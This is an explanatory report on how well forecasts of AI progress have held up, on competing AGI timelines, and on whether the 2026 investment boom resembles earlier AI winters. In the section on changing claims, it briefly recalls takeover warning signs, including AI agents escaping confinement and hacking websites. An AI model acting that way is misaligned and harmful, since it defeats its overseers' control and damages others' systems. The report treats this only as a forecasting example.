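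The form of the answer also affects forecasts. When respondents were asked in how many years the chance of the first event would reach 50 percent, their answers came to 17 years. When others were asked for the chance by fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, their answers implied 34 years. The effect was much larger in a survey about human extinction. According to *A major flaw* (2025), the median answer was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, and about 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X".

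Surveys also differ in their definitions and samples. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked respondents in 2012 and 2013 when a machine would carry out "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person, a much lower bar than doing every task. The median answer was 2040, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Walsh objected in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI.

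The Forecasting Research Institute at first misreported one of its expert panel's forecasts. It asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average answer was 23 percent. The institute published this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. That confused an expected share with a probability, like saying that a candidate expected to get 23 percent of the vote has a 23 percent chance of winning. After readers objected, the institute corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP*.

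The 2023 respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do 39 specific tasks, and some of these estimates can now be checked. They gave AI an even chance of wiring a new house within 17 years, proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals within 22, and solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem within 27. The Navier–Stokes proof came after three years, while robots in 2026 still failed at most household chores, so the respondents were wrong about the order as well as the dates.

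Forecasts for an earlier set of milestones were wrong in a similar way. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, AI could write simple sorting programs in 2021, five years earlier than forecast, but still couldn't fold laundry as well as the best humans, a milestone forecast for about 2021.

### Forecasts whose deadlines have passed

The clearest evidence that good forecasters underestimated AI comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in subjects such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that had been settled. AI reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent.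 Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

The participants expected green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to advance much faster than those technologies did, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a program that just extended the current trend.

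A group that followed AI more closely did better over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people, most recruited through social media and an AI newsletter. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
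| Cybersecurity contest tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Some of the starting values were out of date by the time people answered, which made the task harder. Even so, respondents who were more bullish about AI than almost anyone underestimated the companies' revenue by nearly half. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so you can't use accuracy on next year's benchmarks to judge whose long-range date to believe.

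The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has since underestimated the speed of progress on some technical questions. Its median expert expected the best model to solve 33 percent of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent on one version of the set soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year a model would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

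Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that a 2021 analysis of 64 settled AI questions on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, found weak signs that users had expected progress to be faster than it was. The language models of 2022 and 2023 then surprised most experts. Shifting every forecast earlier or later by a fixed number of years would therefore not have improved accuracy in both periods.

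### Driverless cars and radiologists

In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none that year. At the end of 2024 driverless cars from all companies provided 0.27 percent of American rideshare trips, according to *Introducing LEAP*. In the journal version of the large survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for automating truck drivers than those surveyed in 2016.

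In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because even driverless cars that drive well have to spread from city to city and satisfy one regulator after another. This reasonably explains why services that already work have grown slowly. It doesn't explain why Musk missed his date, since Tesla's cars could not safely drive themselves in 2020, regardless of regulation.

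Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists in 2025. Hinton treated reading images as the whole job, but radiologists also perform procedures, discuss cases with other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

In December 2024, Musk made a bigger claim, writing that AI was "increasingly likely" to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. He was wrong again, since models still had trouble telling the time in 2026. The forecast has no Brier score because he gave no probability for that date.

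### The sceptics' record

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known early critic of AI, observed in 1965 that people playing chess focus on the part of the board that matters, whereas a program has to search through possible moves. Two years later the program Mac Hack beat him at chess. If Dreyfus meant that such a search could never beat the best players, he was refuted in 1997 by Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second. But he was right if he meant that the methods of the 1960s would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser read the original report for his 2016 review and found it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers often misrepresented it, though Dreyfus contributed to this by writing "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the day. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh also judge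 Dreyfus right on many points in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014).

Gary Marcus has made more claims, which must be scored separately. The 2022 claims come from his essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", and the 2025 claim comes from an essay he quoted again in early 2026.

| Claim | Deadline | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning is hitting a wall (2022) | None | Wrong about the four years that followed |
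| Scaling laws may stop holding (2022) | None | Has not clearly happened |
| Deep learning is best where errors matter little (2022) | None | Fair about models working unchecked, too pessimistic about models with a checker |
| AI needs hybrids of networks and symbols (2022) | None | Disputed, because people disagree about what a hybrid is |
| AI will do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks (2024 bet) | End of 2027 | Open |
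| Language models are not a direct route to AGI (2025) | None | Open |

Only the bet has a deadline. Marcus made it with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, and the tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turning published proofs into a form that a program can check. OpenAI's model did something close to the last task for the Navier–Stokes paper, although its Lean code departs from the written argument. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to charity, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000. At those odds, a 9 percent chance of winning makes the bet fair to Marcus, so accepting it required much less confidence than his essays express. Marcus had earlier offered Musk a $100,000 bet against AGI by 2029, which Musk did not accept.

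Many AI researchers share Marcus's doubts about scaling. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The 2026 proofs do not refute them, because a system can prove theorems without the full range of human abilities. It may never be possible to say whether the 76 percent were right, because the question set no date and a model that combines a bigger network with new training methods could count as either a current approach or a new one.

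### The Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis in 2012 as an example of something nobody can forecast. They argued that people can predict work that needs only effort and money, but not a discovery that needs a new insight. Later forecasts for the hypothesis support their argument. In November 2025, isinlor's Metaculus question *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI?* (2020) listed a median date of December 2059 for it. According to thezvi, the median was in the 2040s in July 2026 and was 2035 a week before Levent Alpöge published the proof on 20 November. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" five weeks earlier.

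A median of 2035 means that forecasters saw even odds of a proof by that year. They may still have given 2026 some chance, and scoring them would require knowing that probability. Many Metaculus users also leave old predictions in place, so the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Still, forecasters should have moved further by mid-November, when they knew about the Navier–Stokes proof, the hundreds of October results and OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis.

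The Brier score penalizes a miss like this too little. Claude gave a 0.05 percent probability that the proof would come within a 40-day window, and it did, which gives a Brier score of 0.999. A forecast of 2 percent, 40 times as high, would have scored 0.960, which is hardly better. The logarithmic score, which is calculated the same way as a language model's loss, separates the two forecasts properly, at 7.6 and 3.9.

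In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at even odds, that the proof would come by the end of 2026. He won $200, but one bet is too few to tell foresight from luck.

Forecasts about the Millennium problems depend on small differences in wording. The Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one, and its median expert in 2025 gave a 60 percent chance by 2040. AI's work on Navier–Stokes surely counts as assistance. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, and its median forecast in June 2026 was December 2035. That question might exclude both proofs, because OpenAI's staff passed ideas between groups of agents and Alpöge guided Claude. According to Scientific American, the Navier–Stokes proof solves the problem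 as the Clay Institute wrote it, but not the version many experts imagine, because it needs an outside force.

### Changing the claim afterwards

A week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that around 2006 he and his skeptical colleagues dismissed the idea that AI would take over the world without warning. They said there would first be signs, such as AI agents escaping their confinement and hacking websites, and then AI solving major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Prize Problems. Aaronson thinks those signs have now appeared and admits he was wrong. He accuses others of a "neverending shell game" in which each achievement stops counting once AI has done it.

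Aaronson recalls conversations from twenty years ago without giving names or probabilities, so nobody can score his colleagues' forecasts. The signs are also weaker evidence than he suggests. His colleagues said that a takeover would not come without these signs, but a takeover need not follow even if they appear. Still, anyone who promised to reconsider when AI solved a Millennium problem, and now says that such problems were never important, has changed their claim.

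Optimists also narrow their forecasts afterward. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly about radiologists and had meant only the analysis of images, which is a much easier forecast to defend than advice to stop training them. Others count only the forecasts that came true. Mowshowitz credits a July 2026 post with predicting that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved on 21 November, the day the Lean organizations certified the proof. The same post predicted a proof the following February that scale is a dimension of space. The journalist Dylan Matthews is one of the few to assess his own record openly. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he writes that he once thought people who built their careers around AI were making a bad bet, and that he "bungled" it.

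Fair scoring would start with questions that both sides accept before anyone knows the answers. The questions would need to cover hospitals, factories and roads as well as mathematics, or the choice of subjects would decide the winner. Each side would give probabilities for the same dates, and judges from neither side would settle disputes about wording. The scoring would also include a simple extrapolation of past trends, because a side that can't beat it has shown no special insight. Even a clear win would justify only limited trust in a side's forecasts about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about risks to humanity by 2100.

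## What timelines do the scaling, symbolic and hybrid camps give now?

Forecasters who expect scaled systems to keep improving mostly think AI will match or surpass people between 2027 and the early 2030s. Advocates of hybrid systems and world models tend to give later dates or none, although Ben Goertzel, who builds hybrids, is about as optimistic as anyone who favors scaling. The forecasts are about different events, so an earlier date doesn't always make a forecast bolder.

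| Forecaster | Stated | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually every mental task | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI far beyond human abilities | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
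| Shane Legg | November 2026 | AI that can do the mental tasks most people do | 65% before 2028 (provisional) |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | AI that passes four tests, one of them in robotics | 50% by 2033 |
| Gary Marcus | Mid-2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | Not this decade |
| Ben Goertzel | 2024 | Human-level AGI | Three to eight years |
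| Yann LeCun | 2024 | Human-level AI, using world models | Several years, perhaps ten |
| Hiroaki Kitano | 2021 | AI that makes Nobel-level discoveries | Goal for 2050 |

### How the AI Futures Project arrives at 2027

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, explains its reasoning in the most detail. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive. Roughly, this is AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it couldn't have both. They all think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They expect such a system to design better successors quickly, so AI could surpass top experts at nearly everything soon afterward.

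Until November the group gave most weight to a narrower measure, how much AI speeds up programming. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead describe a simplified version with three inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that programmers at the leading companies worked 2 times as fast with AI as without it. He thought that the extra speed (the factor minus 1) doubled every five months, and that a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI once the factor reached 20. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

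| Change | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Programmers already work 4 times as fast | 13 | September 2027 |
| Programmers work only 1.5 times as fast | 26 | October 2028 |
| The factor has to reach 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Extra speed doubles every 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |

The doubling time of the extra speed matters most. If it is twice as long, so is the wait, whereas halving the present extra speed adds only five months. It is also hard to measure. In surveys, Anthropic's employees had reported going from 1.25 to 4 times their normal speed in seven months, which implies that the extra speed doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because one model had been unusually good, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five, partly out of respect for colleagues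 who sensed slower growth.

The November update uses a broader measure, how much AI speeds up the overall improvement of AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. It found that Anthropic's capability index rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 after that, or 1.9 times as fast, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026). METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues use.

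They stress that this is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because researchers also spend time waiting for experiments to run. If waiting takes up half of a project, then by Amdahl's law researchers would have to do the other half nearly six times as fast to speed up the whole project 1.7-fold.

The group's main model simulates many possible futures under different assumptions. After METR's report, the researchers kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In half of these, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived by February 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of the researchers, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The assumed speed-up from AI therefore changed the forecast more than any other input.

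That February date is fragile because it comes from a small set of unusual simulations. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up at less than 4 percent. The model was so wrong about the present that its forecasts may be wrong too, and its developers have not yet worked out why it failed. When they also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later.

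Simpler methods give somewhat later dates:

- extending the recent improvement in research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run: July or September 2027
- extending Anthropic's chart of how much of its research it has automated: late 2027
- extending the productivity gains that employees report: mid-2028

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because these methods draw heavily on one company's experience over about a year.

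### How solid is the speed-up?

METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, 凤凰网 reports. At 1.1, AI's help would have sped up progress by about 8 percent. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 15 to 30 percent for the year. With a speedup of only 8 percent, the group would have had little reason to bring its forecast forward.

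METR itself warned that the index favors tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees' latest claim was that AI made them up to 12 times as fast, which METR considered very weak evidence. Anthropic's public version of the report leaves out most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure.

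On a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research at those companies than forecasts based on benchmarks imply. Between June and October, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than those forecasts predicted.

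A survey from earlier in 2026 shows how unusual the group's view is. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected AI to reach 80 percent success on eight-hour programming tasks by 2030, and its median superforecaster by 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to be able to do without human researchers before either date. However, the survey was completed before METR's report came out, and the report changed some forecasts. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel, a group of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

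Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation, made the boldest forecast. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, according to Head Topics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026). He cited the acceleration at Anthropic and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month. He thinks AI research could speed up as suddenly as mathematics did.

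Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His forecast seems easier to defend than a confident 2027. The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a long way in both directions within a year. In December 2025 it expected superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. Eli Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was still about 2030 before METR's report.

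### What the companies' leaders expect

Demis Hassabis has changed his forecast even faster. According to *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026), he thought in January 2026 that AGI was five to ten years away, and around the start of June he said it would arrive in 2030, plus or minus a year. In October he said it was two to three years away. His definition of AGI is demanding, since it includes the ability to invent a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. In January he also included physical skills, which robots are far from having.

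Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) attributes part of the Google AI chief's confidence to AI agents that carry out long tasks. It also lists what he thinks is missing: models that keep learning after training, better memory and more consistent reasoning. He therefore expects developers to solve several open problems within three years. He has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments take AGI more seriously, which is a reason to give his exact dates less weight.

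Shane Legg, another cofounder of DeepMind, forecasts a more modest milestone, minimal AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes this as AI that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. Legg would test for it by giving teams of people full access to the system and months to search for weak points. Full AGI would also have exceptional abilities, such as devising scientific theories, and he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with a 50 percent chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. On 25 November he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 above 50 percent, with 65 percent as a provisional estimate, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028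 a 65% shot* (2026).

Legg and Hassabis therefore disagree more than the table suggests. A system that could do ordinary office work by the end of 2027 but not invent new physics would fulfil Legg's forecast but not Hassabis's. Legg's forecast for AI that can do what Hassabis describes is the early 2030s.

Anthropic gives the earliest date, having forecast in 2025 that the "powerful AI" described in Amodei's essay would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that this is unlikely. The year's proofs make the forecast look more plausible in mathematics than in experimental science. OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a goal rather than a forecast. By then it wants an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and safety research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

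Metaculus users were more cautious in February 2026, giving AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, both dates were two years later than they had been a year before, after falling sharply since 2020. The Metaculus question sets four tests for AGI, and one requires a robot that can assemble a model car. An AI that did all of science from a data center would fail that test, so the question may resolve years after AI has transformed research.

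### Cyc, a symbolic forecast with a known outcome

Douglas Lenat's Cyc project attempted to write common sense down as rules. A typical rule might be that a person can't be in two places at once. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the work would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He hoped that by the mid-1990s Cyc would have enough knowledge to learn the rest mostly by reading.

By 2017 Cyc had 24.5 million rules, 98 times as many as Lenat had planned, and it still could not teach itself by reading. The writer Yuxi Liu later put the total effort at about 2,000 person-years and the cost at $200 million. By these figures, Lenat's team wrote about 12,000 rules per person-year instead of the 700 he expected, though the 24.5 million may include many simple facts. His main mistake was to underestimate how many rules common sense requires, which he had no way to measure.

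The AI Futures Project's August method has a similar weakness, because the 20-fold speed-up at which AI could replace programmers is a guess. But the group assumes exponential growth, so a wrong guess changes the date less. If the extra speed had to be 98 times as great as Kokotajlo assumed, the date would be 33 months later, provided the doubling continued. Lenat's team added rules at a steadier pace, so it could not reach a target 98 times as large.

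Lenat was the most persistent advocate of hand-written knowledge, but his last paper, written with Gary Marcus before he died in 2023, proposed a hybrid of Cyc and language models. It is hard to find anyone who still gives a date for AGI from symbolic methods alone.

### Hybrids, world models and the Nobel goal

Ben Goertzel's OpenCog Hyperon aims to be a general-purpose hybrid. It keeps knowledge in a shared network of symbols, which logical inference, neural networks and a search for useful programs can all read and change. Goertzel thinks language models will be part of an AGI but not its core. In early 2024 he said human-level AGI could plausibly arrive in three to eight years, which would be between 2027 and 2032. His forecast depends on Hyperon, or something like it, working at large scale by then, but Hyperon has no public results comparable to those of the leading language models.

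Marcus rules out AGI this decade. He agrees with Hassabis, who said in January that solving Erdős problems is far from true invention and that robots are far from human skill. Marcus's statement gives no date by which hybrids would succeed. This is consistent with his view that researchers lack important ideas, but without a date, no delay could prove him wrong about hybrids.

LeCun said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and that it would need world models. In January 2025 he predicted that a new kind of design would replace current language models within three to five years. The second forecast is more useful because it can be checked by 2030. If most leading AI work still relies on language models then, he will have been wrong about how long they would last, even if world models eventually succeed.

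Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist and Sony executive, proposed the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to build by 2050 an AI that can make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. To meet the "Turing" part, the machine should work so much like a first-rate scientist that the prize committee might not notice it was a machine. Kitano expects the machine to succeed by generating and testing hypotheses on a scale no person could match, without needing a human sense of which ones are important. Symbolic and neural methods could both contribute.

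The year 2050 is a target for organizing research. Kitano had earlier helped set a 2050 target for robot soccer, which was to build a team that could beat the human world champions. Ross King, who built the robot Adam, told *Nature* in 2025 that AI would almost certainly become good enough to win Nobel Prizes, but that this might take 10 years or 50.

### Why the dates differ

LeCun and Marcus think AGI depends on ideas nobody has had yet, and past progress is a poor guide to when someone will have them. The AI Futures Project mostly extends trends in what current methods can do. Hassabis is in between, because he names missing abilities but expects AI to gain them soon.

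Even if a new idea is necessary, AI might help to find it. A search that would take researchers ten years at the pace of 2025 would take about six if AI made it 1.7 times as fast. A Superhuman AI Researcher could shorten that much further, since by definition it would be better than people at this kind of work. But LeCun could accept METR's result without changing his date, because METR measured improvement on well-defined tasks, and replacing the language model is not one. He could also reply that building a Superhuman AI Researcher requires the missing idea, so such a system couldn't help to find it.

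Some disagreements arise because some forecasts date a capability and others date its effects. Legg said in 2024 that AGI might arrive soon but that putting it to practical use was "decades away", because it first had to become cheaper and robots had to improve, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024). Someone who expects AI to surpass experts in 2028 can consistently expect most diseases to remain uncured in 2036. Kitano's goal requires an actual discovery, which in biology means waiting for experiments.

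### Do separate timelines still make sense?

The leading language models write code, run it, search databases and use proof checkers. The AI Futures Project's imagined researcher would surely do the same, so a forecast for "scaled systems" is also a forecast for systems with symbolic tools. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus credits much of the recent improvement to code interpreters, verification and the software around the model, and argues that this vindicates hybrids.

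This makes his own timeline harder to defend. If current systems are hybrid enough to prove him right, he cannot argue that AGI will be late because companies refuse to build hybrids. He has to argue that they are building the wrong kind, or that reliability and an understanding of the world will remain hard anyway. He does make such arguments, and points out that METR's best-known measure of task length requires only 50 percent success and covers only software tasks.

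Separate timelines still make sense for projects that would replace the language model as the core of the system, such as Hyperon and LeCun's world models. Their developers need a new design to work and then to overtake language models, which are improving quickly. For everything else, asking what a forecaster thinks is missing is more informative than sorting forecasts by camp. A forecaster who thinks the missing parts are more computing power and better training can extend recent trends to a date within a few years. Someone who thinks the missing part is an undiscovered idea has no such trend to extend, and should give a wide range of dates rather than a late one.

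## Does the present boom fit the pattern that led to earlier winters?

Most of the conditions that preceded the earlier AI winters are present again, and AI shares fell sharply in November 2026. But customers now pay AI companies tens of billions of dollars a year, and the models were still improving quickly when the shares fell. A market crash would not necessarily end research or stop models from improving.

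### Five conditions that preceded earlier winters

The earlier cuts had different causes, but five conditions recur.

| Condition | Earlier example | Present in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A few funders pay for most of the work | DARPA in the United States, the Science Research Council in Britain | Yes, but they are companies and their lenders |
| Promises come with dates | Simon's ten years for a chess champion | Yes |
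| Demonstrations run ahead of everyday use | Programs that stacked blocks on a table | Partly |
| Systems are expensive to run | People correcting machine translations by hand | Yes |
| Something makes funders reconsider | The ALPAC and Lighthill reports, the collapse of the Lisp machine market | A market fall, but no official review |

### Who pays for the boom

The boom depends heavily on five companies. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reports in *Financing the AI Buildout* that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. It is projected to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be more than the companies' operating cash flow for the first time. Until this year they could pay for data centers with profits from advertising, software and online shopping, which would continue even if AI disappointed.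 Now they also need lenders, whereas DARPA did not rely on credit to fund AI. The Bank of England estimates that large technology firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as last year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

Van Nieuwerburgh expects spending on American data centers to total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or about 3.6 percent of the country's output each year. The comparable figures are 1.1 percent for the dot-com boom and 2.2 percent for the railroads of the 19th century, according to NDTV Profit's *The AI Boom Is Bigger Than Dotcom Bubble*.

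Some of the money invested in AI returns to the investors as sales. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on renting computers. The owner of those computers then spends $7 billion of the rent on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $7 billion in sales, although nobody outside these three companies has paid for anything, and if it stops investing, those sales stop too. Martin's *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?* cites Bank for International Settlements figures showing that more than half of the investment AI firms receive comes from other AI firms. The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports the Bank's warning that such "complex, circular and opaque" financing makes trouble in one place more likely to spread.

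### What the spending has to earn

Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). It took in $4.59 billion in all of 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). The company reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, mostly from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar obligations. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, about 3 percent of revenue, so it was close to covering its costs.

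OpenAI is doing worse. At the end of November its annualized revenue was $50 billion, barely up from two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its own target, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic has commitments of $895 billion, almost all for computing, which equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI's commitments of about $750 billion equal 15 years of its revenue. Chi Onwurah (2026), in *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble*, estimates that the industry will need more than $2.5 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to justify its infrastructure spending. Anthropic and OpenAI together now earn about $118 billion a year. If that were all the industry's revenue, it would have to more than double every year for four years.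 If it were only a third, the industry would have to grow about 63 percent a year. Anthropic grew much faster than that in 2026, so the target is not absurd, but one year without growth would put it out of reach for most companies.

Anthropic's customers also rely partly on the boom. According to The Week's *The AI bubble*, almost half of Anthropic's revenue depends on Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, and many of its customers are AI startups that depend on venture capital. A crash could therefore reduce Anthropic's sales just as borrowing became harder.

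Business use of AI is growing, though it remains limited in many firms. In a survey reported by Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 70 percent of organizations used generative AI in at least one part of their business in 2025. In nearly every business function, fewer than 10 percent used AI agents, the systems behind the year's most impressive demonstrations. The Week puts the share of American businesses using AI at 25 percent in October 2026, up from 13 percent a year earlier. That share is lower than the survey's, but it nearly doubled in a year, and the block-stacking robots of earlier AI research had no comparable growth in business use.

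The AI100 panel concluded in November that "AI is not yet paying its way", because its effects do not appear in macroeconomic data or companies' returns, as Constantin reports. The Bank of England estimates that companies adopting AI became only 0.5 percent more productive over three years, according to The Week. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.7 percentage points to productivity over a decade, a forecast that Wachter and Wachter contrast with Amodei's. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) quotes Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, who sees the potential for "massive productivity gains".

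National statistics miss some of the value of AI. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they pay for it, but companies cannot use that benefit to repay bonds. The AI100 panel's finding resembles ALPAC's verdict on machine translation, since both concern whether the technology earns back its cost. Unlike ALPAC, which advised the agencies that paid for the research, the panel does not advise anyone who controls AI budgets.

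### Promises that nobody can check yet

Machine translation lost its funding partly because its sponsors could measure how far it fell short. By that reasoning, Amodei's promise to end cancer by 2036 is not a great danger to AI funding in 2026, because nobody can say it has failed until then. Missed revenue targets are more dangerous because investors can check revenue every quarter.

Meanwhile, some investors gave Isomorphic Labs $5 billion before it had tested a drug in people, in a deal that reportedly valued it at $50 billion. At that valuation, it is worth more than Biogen, which sells billions of dollars' worth of medicine a year, according to the column in Mint. Schrödinger, whose software helped to design the psoriasis pill zasocitinib, is worth less than $2 billion. Some of the gap may be reasonable, because drugmakers that run trials and sell medicines usually keep most of the profit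 and Isomorphic is building its own clinical development operation, but the rest is a bet on future results.

### The market fall of November 2026

The Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.28 percent on Friday 20 November and 10 percent over that week, its worst weekly fall since March 2020. By that Friday, seven large technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion in value in a month and a half, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026).

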